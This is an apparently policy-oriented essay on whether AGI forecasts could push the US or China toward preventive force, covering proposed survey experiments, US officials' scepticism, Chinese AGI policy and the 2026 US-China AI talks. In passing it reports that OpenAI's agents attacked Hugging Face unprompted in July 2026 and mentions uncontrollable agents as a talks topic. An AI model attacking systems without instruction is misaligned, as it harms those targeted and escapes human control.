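Researchers have already used experiments to study support for preventive force. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans and Britons about striking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support for a strike was about 11 percentage points lower among Americans, and 13 among Britons, when the country was described as a democracy. Respondents were randomly assigned to read about a democracy or a non-democracy, so prior distrust of foreign countries could not explain the difference.

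The same design would work for AGI. Every participant would read about one crisis, such as China moving a large share of its best AI chips to a single guarded site while American intelligence disagrees about the reason. The briefing would then include a claim about AGI, with four features chosen at random.

| Feature | Version A | Version B | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast date | AGI in two years | AGI in ten years | Whether a short timeline changes the choice |
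| Source | An AI company's chief executive | An intelligence agency | Whether participants discount an interested speaker |
| Length of the lead | Ten years | One year | Whether the promise of a lasting advantage matters |
| Country ahead | United States | China | Whether the leader is readier to attack than the follower |

Another group would read about the chips but not about AGI. Without this control group, researchers could compare the effects of different AGI claims but could not tell whether hearing any claim made a difference.

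Participants would first say whether to decide now or wait six months for better intelligence, as a measure of urgency. They would then choose among doing nothing, opening talks, tightening export controls, covert sabotage, an open cyberattack and a missile strike. Finally, they would say when they themselves expected AGI. This answer would help researchers tell whether the claim had failed to persuade participants or had persuaded them without changing their choices. For example, someone who read that AGI was two years away but answered "2050" did not believe the claim.

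Theories disagree about how a short timeline would affect support for talks. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a model without human players to argue that inspections deter cheating less as AGI approaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating on an agreement brings a one-off gain of 3, and that a country caught cheating loses cooperation worth 1 a year until AGI arrives. That country would lose 10 if AGI were ten years off, which is more than it gained, but only 2 if AGI were two years off. By this reasoning, a short timeline should weaken support for talks.

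A meeting organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) suggests a smaller effect. Participants, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, broadly agreed that the risks of more capable AI did not depend on a single technological milestone. People with this view have less reason to change their recommendations when the expected date of AGI changes.

The experiment would need many more people than the exercises have had. Suppose 30% of those who read "ten years" would support sabotage, compared with 40% of those who read "two years". To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, or 700 in all. They could use the same 700 people to test all four features, because half of them would see each version of each feature. They would need about 2,800 people to test whether a short timeline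 matters more when the lead would last, if a lasting lead increased the timeline's effect by 10 points.

No one will recruit 2,800 national security officials, and with 100 the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. It would be sensible to run the full experiment with the public and give officials a shorter version that varies only the date and the source. A sample of about 100 is within reach. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten RAND exercises about an AI-designed virus with 119 people, and RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials each.

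Group exercises could be randomised too, but players in the same room influence one another, so each session counts as roughly one observation. If "Two Moonshots" were run six times, three with a 12-month Chinese target and three with a ten-year one, all three groups with the short target might choose sabotage while the other three refused. That result would be weaker evidence than it looks, because if the date had no effect and three of the six groups were going to choose sabotage anyway, chance would produce that exact split one time in 20.

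Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Leaders need to know how powerful AI may become, but convincing them could raise the odds of an attack. Researchers could therefore give half of the participants one more paragraph explaining how an attack might fail and how China might retaliate. If that paragraph reduced participants' support for strikes but not their sense of urgency, advisers would have a way to warn officials without pushing them towards force.

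## Weighing officials' scepticism

People who join an exercise about AGI usually take it seriously already, but the two men who did much to shape the White House's AI policy in 2025 publicly dismissed talk of imminent AGI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was the senior policy adviser on AI. Both still wanted the United States to beat China at AI. Sceptical officials may therefore be less interested in stopping a rival but feel just as much urgency to outrun it. Their scepticism may also be fragile, since officials who ignore warnings could be badly shaken when one comes true.

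### Four different doubts

An official can doubt that AGI is near, that it would be decisive, that armed forces could absorb it quickly, or that the person giving the warning is impartial. Each doubt weakens a different step in the reasoning from the claim to a decision.

| Doubt | What it weakens | What the official may still want |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is not near | The belief that a decision about AGI cannot wait | Steady competition with China |
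| AGI would not be decisive | The case for stopping a rival by force | To lead in AI for economic reasons |
| Armed forces would absorb it slowly | The fear of a sudden shift in power | Faster military adoption at home |
| The messenger has an interest | Belief in the forecast | Independent tests and better intelligence |

Several mild doubts can together have a large effect. In the earlier made-up example of two states, attacking was worthwhile only if an official thought a large shift in power was more than 26% likely. Suppose an official sees a 60% chance that the rival gets AGI next year, a 60% chance that it would then be decisive, and a 60% chance that the rival's forces could use it before anyone caught up. The chance of the shift is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the official has no reason to attack. If an impressive demonstration raises only the first number to 90%, the chance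 of the shift rises to 32%. One surprise could therefore persuade a mild sceptic to attack, but not if war carried a 5% risk of nuclear retaliation, which raised the threshold to 44%.

### What officials said in 2025

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). These narratives had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Sacks wrote that the leading models instead performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He added that people still had to set AI's goals, give it context and check its output, and he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

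Sacks' argument is mainly that no single AI will dominate, which is how Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) presents it. It is weaker evidence about when AGI might arrive. The models' similar scores show that none had taken off by August 2025, but *AI 2027* placed its turning point in 2027. Sacks also acknowledged that "this could change".

His argument about competition has held up better than his argument that AI depends on people. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. But that same month Krishnan counted Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models very close to the best in the world. This evidence of competition, like Abiri's benchmark figures, would lose its force if AI began to do most AI research.

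In 2025 Krishnan declared on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been proven wrong. He was angry at having been misled when one of *AI 2027*'s creators pushed back his own forecast date for AGI, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. But a forecast that slips by a few years is still a short timeline, so the delay was weaker evidence against imminent AGI than Krishnan took it to be.

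Other officials questioned the motives of those giving warnings. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, recalls Vice President Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November Sacks blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

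Sacks, one of the sceptics, kept financial ties to a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI while he helped to write the rules for it, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. An official who discounts a laboratory's warning because of its investors should also discount Sacks's reassurance because of these ties.

### Why armed forces may be slow

The Cipher Brief, a national security website, described a gap of three to seven months between the best American models and open Chinese ones. It called a lead of that size "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told the site that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was turning a prototype into a system that people trust in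 operations. That takes clean data, secure networks, clear authority and someone accountable for mistakes. Many military AI systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut.

Belief in slow adoption does not always make officials calmer. Estes worried that China might put adequate models to military use faster than the United States could. In his "speed wins" memo of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated slowness as a fault to correct. In their threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, the intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. An official who expects adoption to take ten years may want to start today. But this urgency is about buying and training, and gives nobody much reason to attack a laboratory.

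### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the changes that people and organisations must make before those products have much effect. Progress at one stage does not guarantee progress at the next.

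Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification as an example of slow adoption. Electric motors had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work before they could benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes could kill people. They also distinguish an AI's abilities from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control.

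For security officials, this is mainly an argument that AGI would not be decisive. A country could build it first and still spend years putting it to use, while its rivals copied or adapted. The argument does not depend on AI research slowing down, so the impressive new models of 2026 do not refute it. Adoption figures from that year fit it quite well. Although American companies had the best models, the United States ranked 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore, according to Stanford University figures cited by The Cipher Brief.

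Cyberattacks are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a bank's software does not have to wait for the bank to reorganise. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at exploiting such flaws that the White House opposed giving it to more companies. Defenders can use the same ability, and Platformer notes that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. But thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments then have to install the fixes, which is the kind of institutional work that Narayanan and Kapoor say takes time. Slow adoption can therefore help the attacker. Officials have good grounds to expect delay with drones and command systems, but weaker grounds with hacking.

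### The argument that AGI is a story about the end of the world

Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, doubts the whole account. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, he compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy and to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that aims to persuade without interest in truth. He sees motives for such talk among AI companies, defence contractors and government acquisition offices, which can all sell or fund more if China seems about to win.

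Lindsay mainly criticises a book that Henry Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt and others. It describes AI as both a key determinant of world order and an indiscriminate source of instability. It also predicts that leaders will lose trust in their best intelligence, yet that machines will kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay argues that a contradictory story about AGI can justify any policy, just as a contradiction in logic implies any statement.

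He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. He says war depends on judgements about goals and values, which he thinks remain as human as they were in the Bronze Age. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn".

The contradictions are a reason to distrust the book, but they are not evidence that AGI is impossible. A technology can also bring order to one place and disorder to another. Lindsay's estimate depends on a strict definition of AGI as a single system that surpasses people in every area of thought. Officials who took the estimate as general reassurance would have been badly prepared for 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face without needing human judgement or any stake in the outcome.

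Lindsay's list of ordinary dangers is more useful to officials. It includes leaders who expect too much of AI, miscalculate, and end up in long wars that it fails to win. This danger exists whether or not AGI is near. A leader who overrates AI may also overrate what a cyberattack on a rival's laboratories can achieve, much like the overconfident teams in Schneider and colleagues' crisis game.

### What sceptics still wanted to do about China

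Sacks thought AGI was overhyped but still worried about China. His August 2025 post praised competition among American companies because it "helps America win the AI race". Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose that race. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that in May he told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities "within the next six months or so" and that the United States had to harden its systems now. His estimate for this danger was shorter than most AGI forecasters' timelines for AGI.

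Competition with China also contributed to Krishnan's sense of urgency. He told the legal podcast Law Disrupted, in *Inside White House AI Policy*, that the White House called him in before he had taken the job because officials up to the president wanted to know about DeepSeek's new model. He said the administration's whole worldview was about winning the race with China.

Sacks was less keen on preventive action, even in the mild form of denial. Platformer describes him as a vocal supporter of looser controls on chip exports to China. Officials who were more afraid of AI favoured denial. In May 2026 an official described Hegseth and Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, as "AI hawks who are afraid of it". They wanted to do everything possible to stop AI from reaching China, according to a Politico account relayed in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s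 Sudden U-Turn*.

Three men are too few to establish a general rule, and Sacks's investments and Hegseth's job might explain their positions regardless of their beliefs about AGI. Still, their disagreement is what we would expect if scepticism reduces interest in prevention but not in competition. Believing that AGI is near makes extreme measures easier to defend. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argued in a critique of Aschenbrenner that if superintelligence were about to decide everything, security powers could "justify nearly anything" to get there first.

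### Whether experience with AI makes officials calmer

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) uses construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things in concrete detail, to explain why some threat stories persuade people and others do not. Researchers who use commercial AI every day know where it fails, and they weigh stories about a threat to civilisation against that experience. Almost nobody in Washington has used China's secret military systems, so threat stories about those systems meet less resistance.

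If this is right, an official who works with a chatbot might discount warnings about American AI and still fear Chinese AI. The scepticism of August 2025 fits the theory, because it followed the release of a model that anyone could try and many found disappointing. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that the launch would make preparing for transformative AI seem less urgent to policymakers. Secrecy also affects estimates of China as we would expect from the theory. Carlos Perez, a security researcher, told The Cipher Brief that China has models it does not release, so the gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

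With Mythos, by contrast, officials grew more alarmed as they learned what it could do. Krishnan recalled that Vance would ask who was going to protect the water treatment plant in Indiana, which might not have much of a security budget. Such a concrete worry made the threat more persuasive.

Max partly allows for such cases, writing that as AI approaches a decisive military advantage, its real abilities will increasingly support the security argument, whatever people have experienced. Apart from that exception, the theory can explain both calm and alarm, and Max leaves it to future research to look for these effects among people who govern AI. In a testable version, direct experience would move officials' fears up or down towards what a system can really do. If that version is right, plans to hide AI development behind security clearances have a drawback, because fewer officials could check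 a frightening story for themselves.

### Who changed position in 2026

Accounts differ on how much notice the government had of Mythos. Politico's sources said officials knew of it in February. Krishnan remembered getting one or two weeks' warning before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme to give selected organisations access. He said the government felt "caught by surprise". GZERO Media reported that three days after the model came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks. By early May officials were considering government reviews of powerful models before release, an idea from the Biden administration that some of them had mocked.

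Vance was "alarmed" after a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies, according to press reports summarised by The Jerusalem Post. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that ultimately led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

| Official | Before Mythos | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
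| JD Vance | Dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (February 2025) | Worried about attacks on local infrastructure |
| Howard Lutnick | Said people had used national security as a guise for regulation (June 2025) | Signed a letter that led to the takedown of two models |
| Sriram Krishnan | Said imminent AGI had been proven wrong (2025) | Expected models to get better faster, and called the next 18 months to two years critical (July 2026) |
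| David Sacks | Called AGI overhyped (August 2025) | Wanted systems hardened at once (May 2026), but still opposed Amodei on regulation (August 2026) |

Krishnan denies that the administration reversed itself. He says it always wanted little bureaucracy and knew that AI carried risks, and he points to passages in the Action Plan as proof. Either way, officials became more cautious in response to what a model could do, rather than to a forecast, as Senator Banks did. People who distrusted Anthropic's motives did not have to take its word, since the National Security Agency could try the model.

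Mythos was one of several causes. The Week's *AI* lists it as the first of three big changes behind the new policy, and GZERO Media points to voters' growing dislike of AI and data centres. Staff changes mattered too. Sacks stepped back from daily work on AI and Krishnan left at the end of June. Influence passed to other people, so the government could become less sceptical even if none of its sceptics changed his mind.

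The sceptics also won some arguments. In May Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute phone call to drop a planned order on government access to new models, although Trump later signed a more limited one. In August *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks had compared Amodei's ideas to the offices that issue American driving licences. By September senior officials were meeting almost daily to discuss guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and rejected the idea of an industry-funded regulator. On 23 September *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable". Six days later Trump signed the White House Accord with the AI companies.

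### Whether scepticism leads to panic or prevents it

Officials who have dismissed a danger might overreact when it appears. In 2026 there was little public sign of officials overreacting to China. Most of the new measures concerned American models, and in May Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The closest thing to an overreaction came in July, after the release of Kimi K3, when the White House considered banning Chinese open models from the United States, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #178*. Such a ban would keep the models off American computers but would not stop China from building them.

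But Mythos came from an American company that gave the government advance notice and access. If a Chinese laboratory produced the next surprise, officials could not count on either. They might know only that something had happened and that they had been wrong to be confident.

People who think scepticism protects against panic can support their view with simple arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic sees a 2% chance that China will have AGI within a year, and a believer sees a 30% chance. Both then learn of a demonstration that is ten times as likely to happen if China is that close as if it is not. The sceptic's estimate should rise to about 17% and the believer's to about 81%, so a sceptic who reasons well raises their estimate by less and ends up much less worried.

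Scepticism leads to panic only if something else also goes wrong. Embarrassed officials might abandon their old judgement completely, or they might have prepared so little that only drastic measures are left. Events in 2026 offer some support for the second possibility. The Trump administration had ended the Biden administration's testing requirements, then had to arrange early access to new models in a hurry. It could do so partly because the Commerce Department had renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025 instead of closing it.

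Researchers could separate these explanations by asking officials for their AGI estimates and preferred measures before a surprise, then again a week and six months after it. Former sceptics should demand harsher action against China than people who expected AGI all along if scepticism is brittle, and milder action if it protects against panic. RAND could run a quicker version as an exercise. It would record each player's view of AGI at the start, announce a Chinese breakthrough in the second turn, and give a random half of the groups a contingency plan that avoids force. If sceptics called for sabotage only when they had no plan, poor preparation would be a likelier cause of panic than doubt about AGI.

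## How American claims are heard in Beijing

American officials can discount a company's warning because they know what the company wants from them, but Chinese officials hear the same warning from a rival country. A state that thinks it is behind has the most to fear from the other side's breakthrough, even if, as Burdette and Demelash argue, the state that is ahead is more likely to attack. Its fear also depends on what it expects the winner to do, and American talk of decisive victory is evidence about what the United States would do if it won.

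On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also said "whoever wins SI wins". In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that China could "never get ahead" of the United States in AI, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (AP, 2026). Chinese officials may dismiss such remarks as boasting for voters, but they could also conclude that Washington would use AGI against them, even if they don't believe it is near.

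### What Chinese plans mean by "general" AI

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, released in March 2026, encourages work on AI agents, robots and similar technologies. The same sentence ends with an instruction to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, usually translated as AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

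The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the 140-page plan mentions AGI in less than half a sentence, and infers that the planners probably don't understand what AGI is. One commenter says the Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may be better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", in which case the planners were asking for versatile AI, not a machine that matches people at everything. Another says the half-sentence should still be taken seriously because officials' promotions usually depend on the priorities in a five-year plan.

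Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from autumn 2025, makes the fullest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI in the American sense. Its best evidence is that the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and that Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025 that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

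Its evidence about the national leadership relies more on translation. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi* in AI. Jamestown first translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but the Chinese has no word meaning "decisive" and is closer to getting in early and gaining an edge. Further on, Jamestown translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". An American official who saw only the first version could think Xi had endorsed the claim that AI will give one country a decisive advantage.

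Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, reads the same record differently. He told the House China committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). In his newsletter, High Capacity, he examines measures that the city of Beijing issued in 2023, which Jamestown presents as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan finds that the city seems to use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably in the measures, and that it promises the usual support for computing, data and models rather than a transformation of society.

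The national plans fit Chan's reading better, because they mostly concern putting AI to use. Cowhig (2026) describes the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds the same emphasis in the Five-Year Plan, and Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Beijing may still be ambitious. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS expected planners to bet heavily on robots and other AI systems.

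American Affairs describes a school of Chinese thinkers who doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and see more promise in machines that learn from the physical world. The journal considers another view more influential, in which AI resembles electricity and the gains go to whoever uses it widely. Officials who think this way have less reason to fear that a sudden breakthrough at one laboratory will decide the competition.

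CNAS takes a position between Jamestown's and Chan's. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that its approach is a messy and still-developing mix of all four. He writes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This seems the safest reading, because it allows for real AGI projects without assuming that the government has organised its AI policy around them.

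### Chinese companies that do talk about AGI

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Jamestown quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as saying in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. High Capacity reports that many of China's leading AI executives, including DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, talk openly about pursuing AGI.

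These statements need the same scrutiny as American ones, since Alibaba sells the computing power that such a project would use. Xi's 2025 meeting with Liang doesn't show that Xi shares Liang's goal. Spending also differs between the two countries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced by four American technology giants for 2026 at $650 billion and says that China's companies "are playing a different game". The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race between the two countries misleading, because American companies are the ones racing.

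Analysts in each country can mistake the other's ordinary AI policy for part of a race to AGI. An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based site, describes the first Trump administration's AI policies as reinforcing a strategy of leadership in AGI, and traces that strategy through the policy package of July 2025. But Trump's 2019 order was about AI in general, and the Action Plan in the July package never mentions AGI.

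### Who has answered, and with what authority

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the government's position on 14 September 2026, when he answered a question about Amodei's essay, which had warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He did not discuss whether AI was about to become as dangerous as Amodei claimed.

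The Commerce Ministry was more combative five days earlier, after American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusation further evidence that Washington was pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said it was willing to hold talks with the U.S. government.

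Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the fullest account of what worries Beijing in a signed essay published on 13 September in an official magazine on internet policy. It came out a day after Amodei's, so Chen was probably not replying to it. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, called the essay Beijing's most senior and detailed statement so far on the security risks of AI. Chen's essay lists six:

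- political subversion with deepfakes and automated propaganda
- cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks
- foreign monopoly over the technology
- disruption of social governance
- changes in how wars are fought

None of the six is the arrival of AGI. On cyberattacks, Chen cites Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which he says mark a new phase in which attacks become fully automatic and AI fights AI. He was responding to what existing models can do, as were Senator Banks and the White House officials who changed position in 2026. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, reports that he also called AI a new arena of rivalry between great powers and wanted more research on chips and the basic principles of AI. American AI has evidently made him feel some urgency, and at least in public he proposes building faster and defending better rather than stopping anyone else.

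World Journal, citing the *New York Times*, quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, as saying the essay shows that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared human problem. He also read it as a warning before the September summit that China would not give up its political security in exchange for a safety agreement.

State media are harsher than the ministries. An editorial in the state-run Global Times, quoted by WYSO, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Earlier that month, Global Times responded to the CNAS report on AGI by comparing talk of striking data centres to terrorism. It said that American containment of China had slipped "from a contest over rules into fantasies of force", and warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could become targets if a rival labelled them a strategic threat. Its editors want to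 anger readers at home and abroad, so the article is weak evidence of what military planners concluded.

Other Chinese-language coverage of the CNAS report was mixed. Guancha, a nationalist news site, objected that a technology that did not yet exist had become a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. In a report by Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, a researcher at a local AI institute saw the proposal as a sign of American anxiety. An unsigned commentary on Chinese Press, a site for Chinese readers in Canada, thought such talk poisoned the atmosphere but pointed out that a think tank's report is not a government decision, a distinction American analysts should hope Chinese officials also make.

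Chinese officials would have trouble treating the Manhattan Project recommendation as private opinion, because Congress created the commission that issued it. They could read MAIM as an offer to agree on limits or as notice that Americans regard sabotage of Chinese laboratories as normal. The more plausible reading would depend on what else Washington was doing at the time.

Scholars with links to policymakers can say things that ministries won't. A contributor to a publication by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, wrote that many experts in both countries have similar worries about where AI is heading, and that some risks are too large for one country to handle. In an NPR report republished by WYSO, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a New York think tank, raised an obvious question from Beijing's side about what cooperation would consist of if the United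 States wants China's help making the most advanced AI safe while denying it the chips to build such AI.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments described each step of their diplomacy differently.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders discussed guardrails, and their representatives would set up a channel for talks | The leaders agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI |
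| Washington, September | A "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", with first talks in November | A "China-US AI Dialogue", with the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | The two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" |

The Chinese account of the May summit comes from Guo, quoted in Gong's *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue's first session took place in September, before Xi reached Washington, when Chinese and American trade negotiators met in the United States for their eighth round of talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that this was the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues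 on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, terms diplomats can use even when the two sides disagree considerably.

At the White House on 24 September, Trump and Xi agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports Washington's name for the dialogue and the agenda items Bessent suggested, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. Chinese officials kept to the term "artificial intelligence". When a reporter asked whether China was moving towards the American model of governance, Guo said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*. In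 Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he called the dialogue integral to a relationship of "strategic stability".

Washington calls all AI "Super Intelligence," so a Chinese negotiator who took the phrase literally might think that a rule applied only to systems far more capable than today's.

The November understanding is even less precise. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, and VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese version in the table is Xinhua's wording of what Xi told Trump, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording is broad enough to include the military but does not mention it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement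 would work or who would monitor it. In 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

Even a clear, written version would do little to limit preventive action. It would rule out letting a machine launch a major attack, but a president could still personally order a strike on a data centre. Neither side is known to have promised to leave the other's AI projects alone.

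### Alarm or trade

Trade politics explains much of how the talks came about. Trade negotiators held the first session, and Bessent, who led for the United States, was also managing the tariff dispute. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that his 10 November speech covered the AI dialogue, farm purchases and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The summit also survived events that might have spoiled it. Washington tightened chip restrictions three days before the leaders met, and the spying allegations involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not come up, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both governments apparently wanted good relations, and AI gave them a useful way to show progress.

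Alarm explains what the American and Chinese governments discussed better than it explains why they began talking. They had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before the shocks of 2026. The May 2026 summit came a month after Mythos had alarmed the White House, and by September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Bessent's proposed agenda included uncontrollable agents.

Most likely, the trade truce made regular meetings possible and the new models gave officials something urgent to discuss. Bessent handled both trade and AI, so his motives are hard to separate. If the incident channel kept working during a serious trade dispute, while tariffs were rising, that would suggest both sides valued it for its own sake. Either way, forecasts of AGI have had little visible effect on the talks.

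### What Beijing's silence about AGI could mean

Outsiders know very little about what Xi and the small group around him believe about AGI. Their public indifference to it is weak evidence that they dismiss it in private. Leaders who thought AGI was close and decisive might publish the same plans about factories and hospitals as leaders who thought it was distant, because announcing a race would invite tighter export controls or worse.

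China's behaviour is somewhat more informative. Chinese companies still give away some of their best models, such as Kimi K3. Beijing would be unlikely to allow this if it thought such models were about to decide the balance of power, though it might do so to weaken American competitors while Chinese laboratories caught up. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building its own chip industry. If he was right, Beijing was putting self-reliance ahead of speed, which makes more sense if it does not expect AGI next year. But he was defending the administration's chip policy at the time, and Nvidia had said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

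CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an earlier Georgetown University study, did describe a Chinese push towards AGI. It also warned that the United States and its allies could not gather detailed enough information to make rational decisions, and that agreements based on trust would be worthless without access to Chinese scientific literature. To tell whether Beijing has changed its mind, analysts should watch for leading laboratories that suddenly stop publishing or releasing models, and for large numbers of the best chips going to a single site. Either would be stronger evidence than another mention of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a plan.

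## Comparing with earlier technology scares

American officials have had to guess at a secretive rival's weapons before. In the 1950s they did not know how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union was building, and in 2002 they did not know whether Iraq was building a nuclear bomb. People arguing about AGI can easily pick whichever case suits them. Those who think the danger is exaggerated cite the missile gap, because most of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared did not exist, while those who think it is real can cite the Soviet atomic bomb, which arrived earlier than most American experts had expected.

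### Choosing the cases

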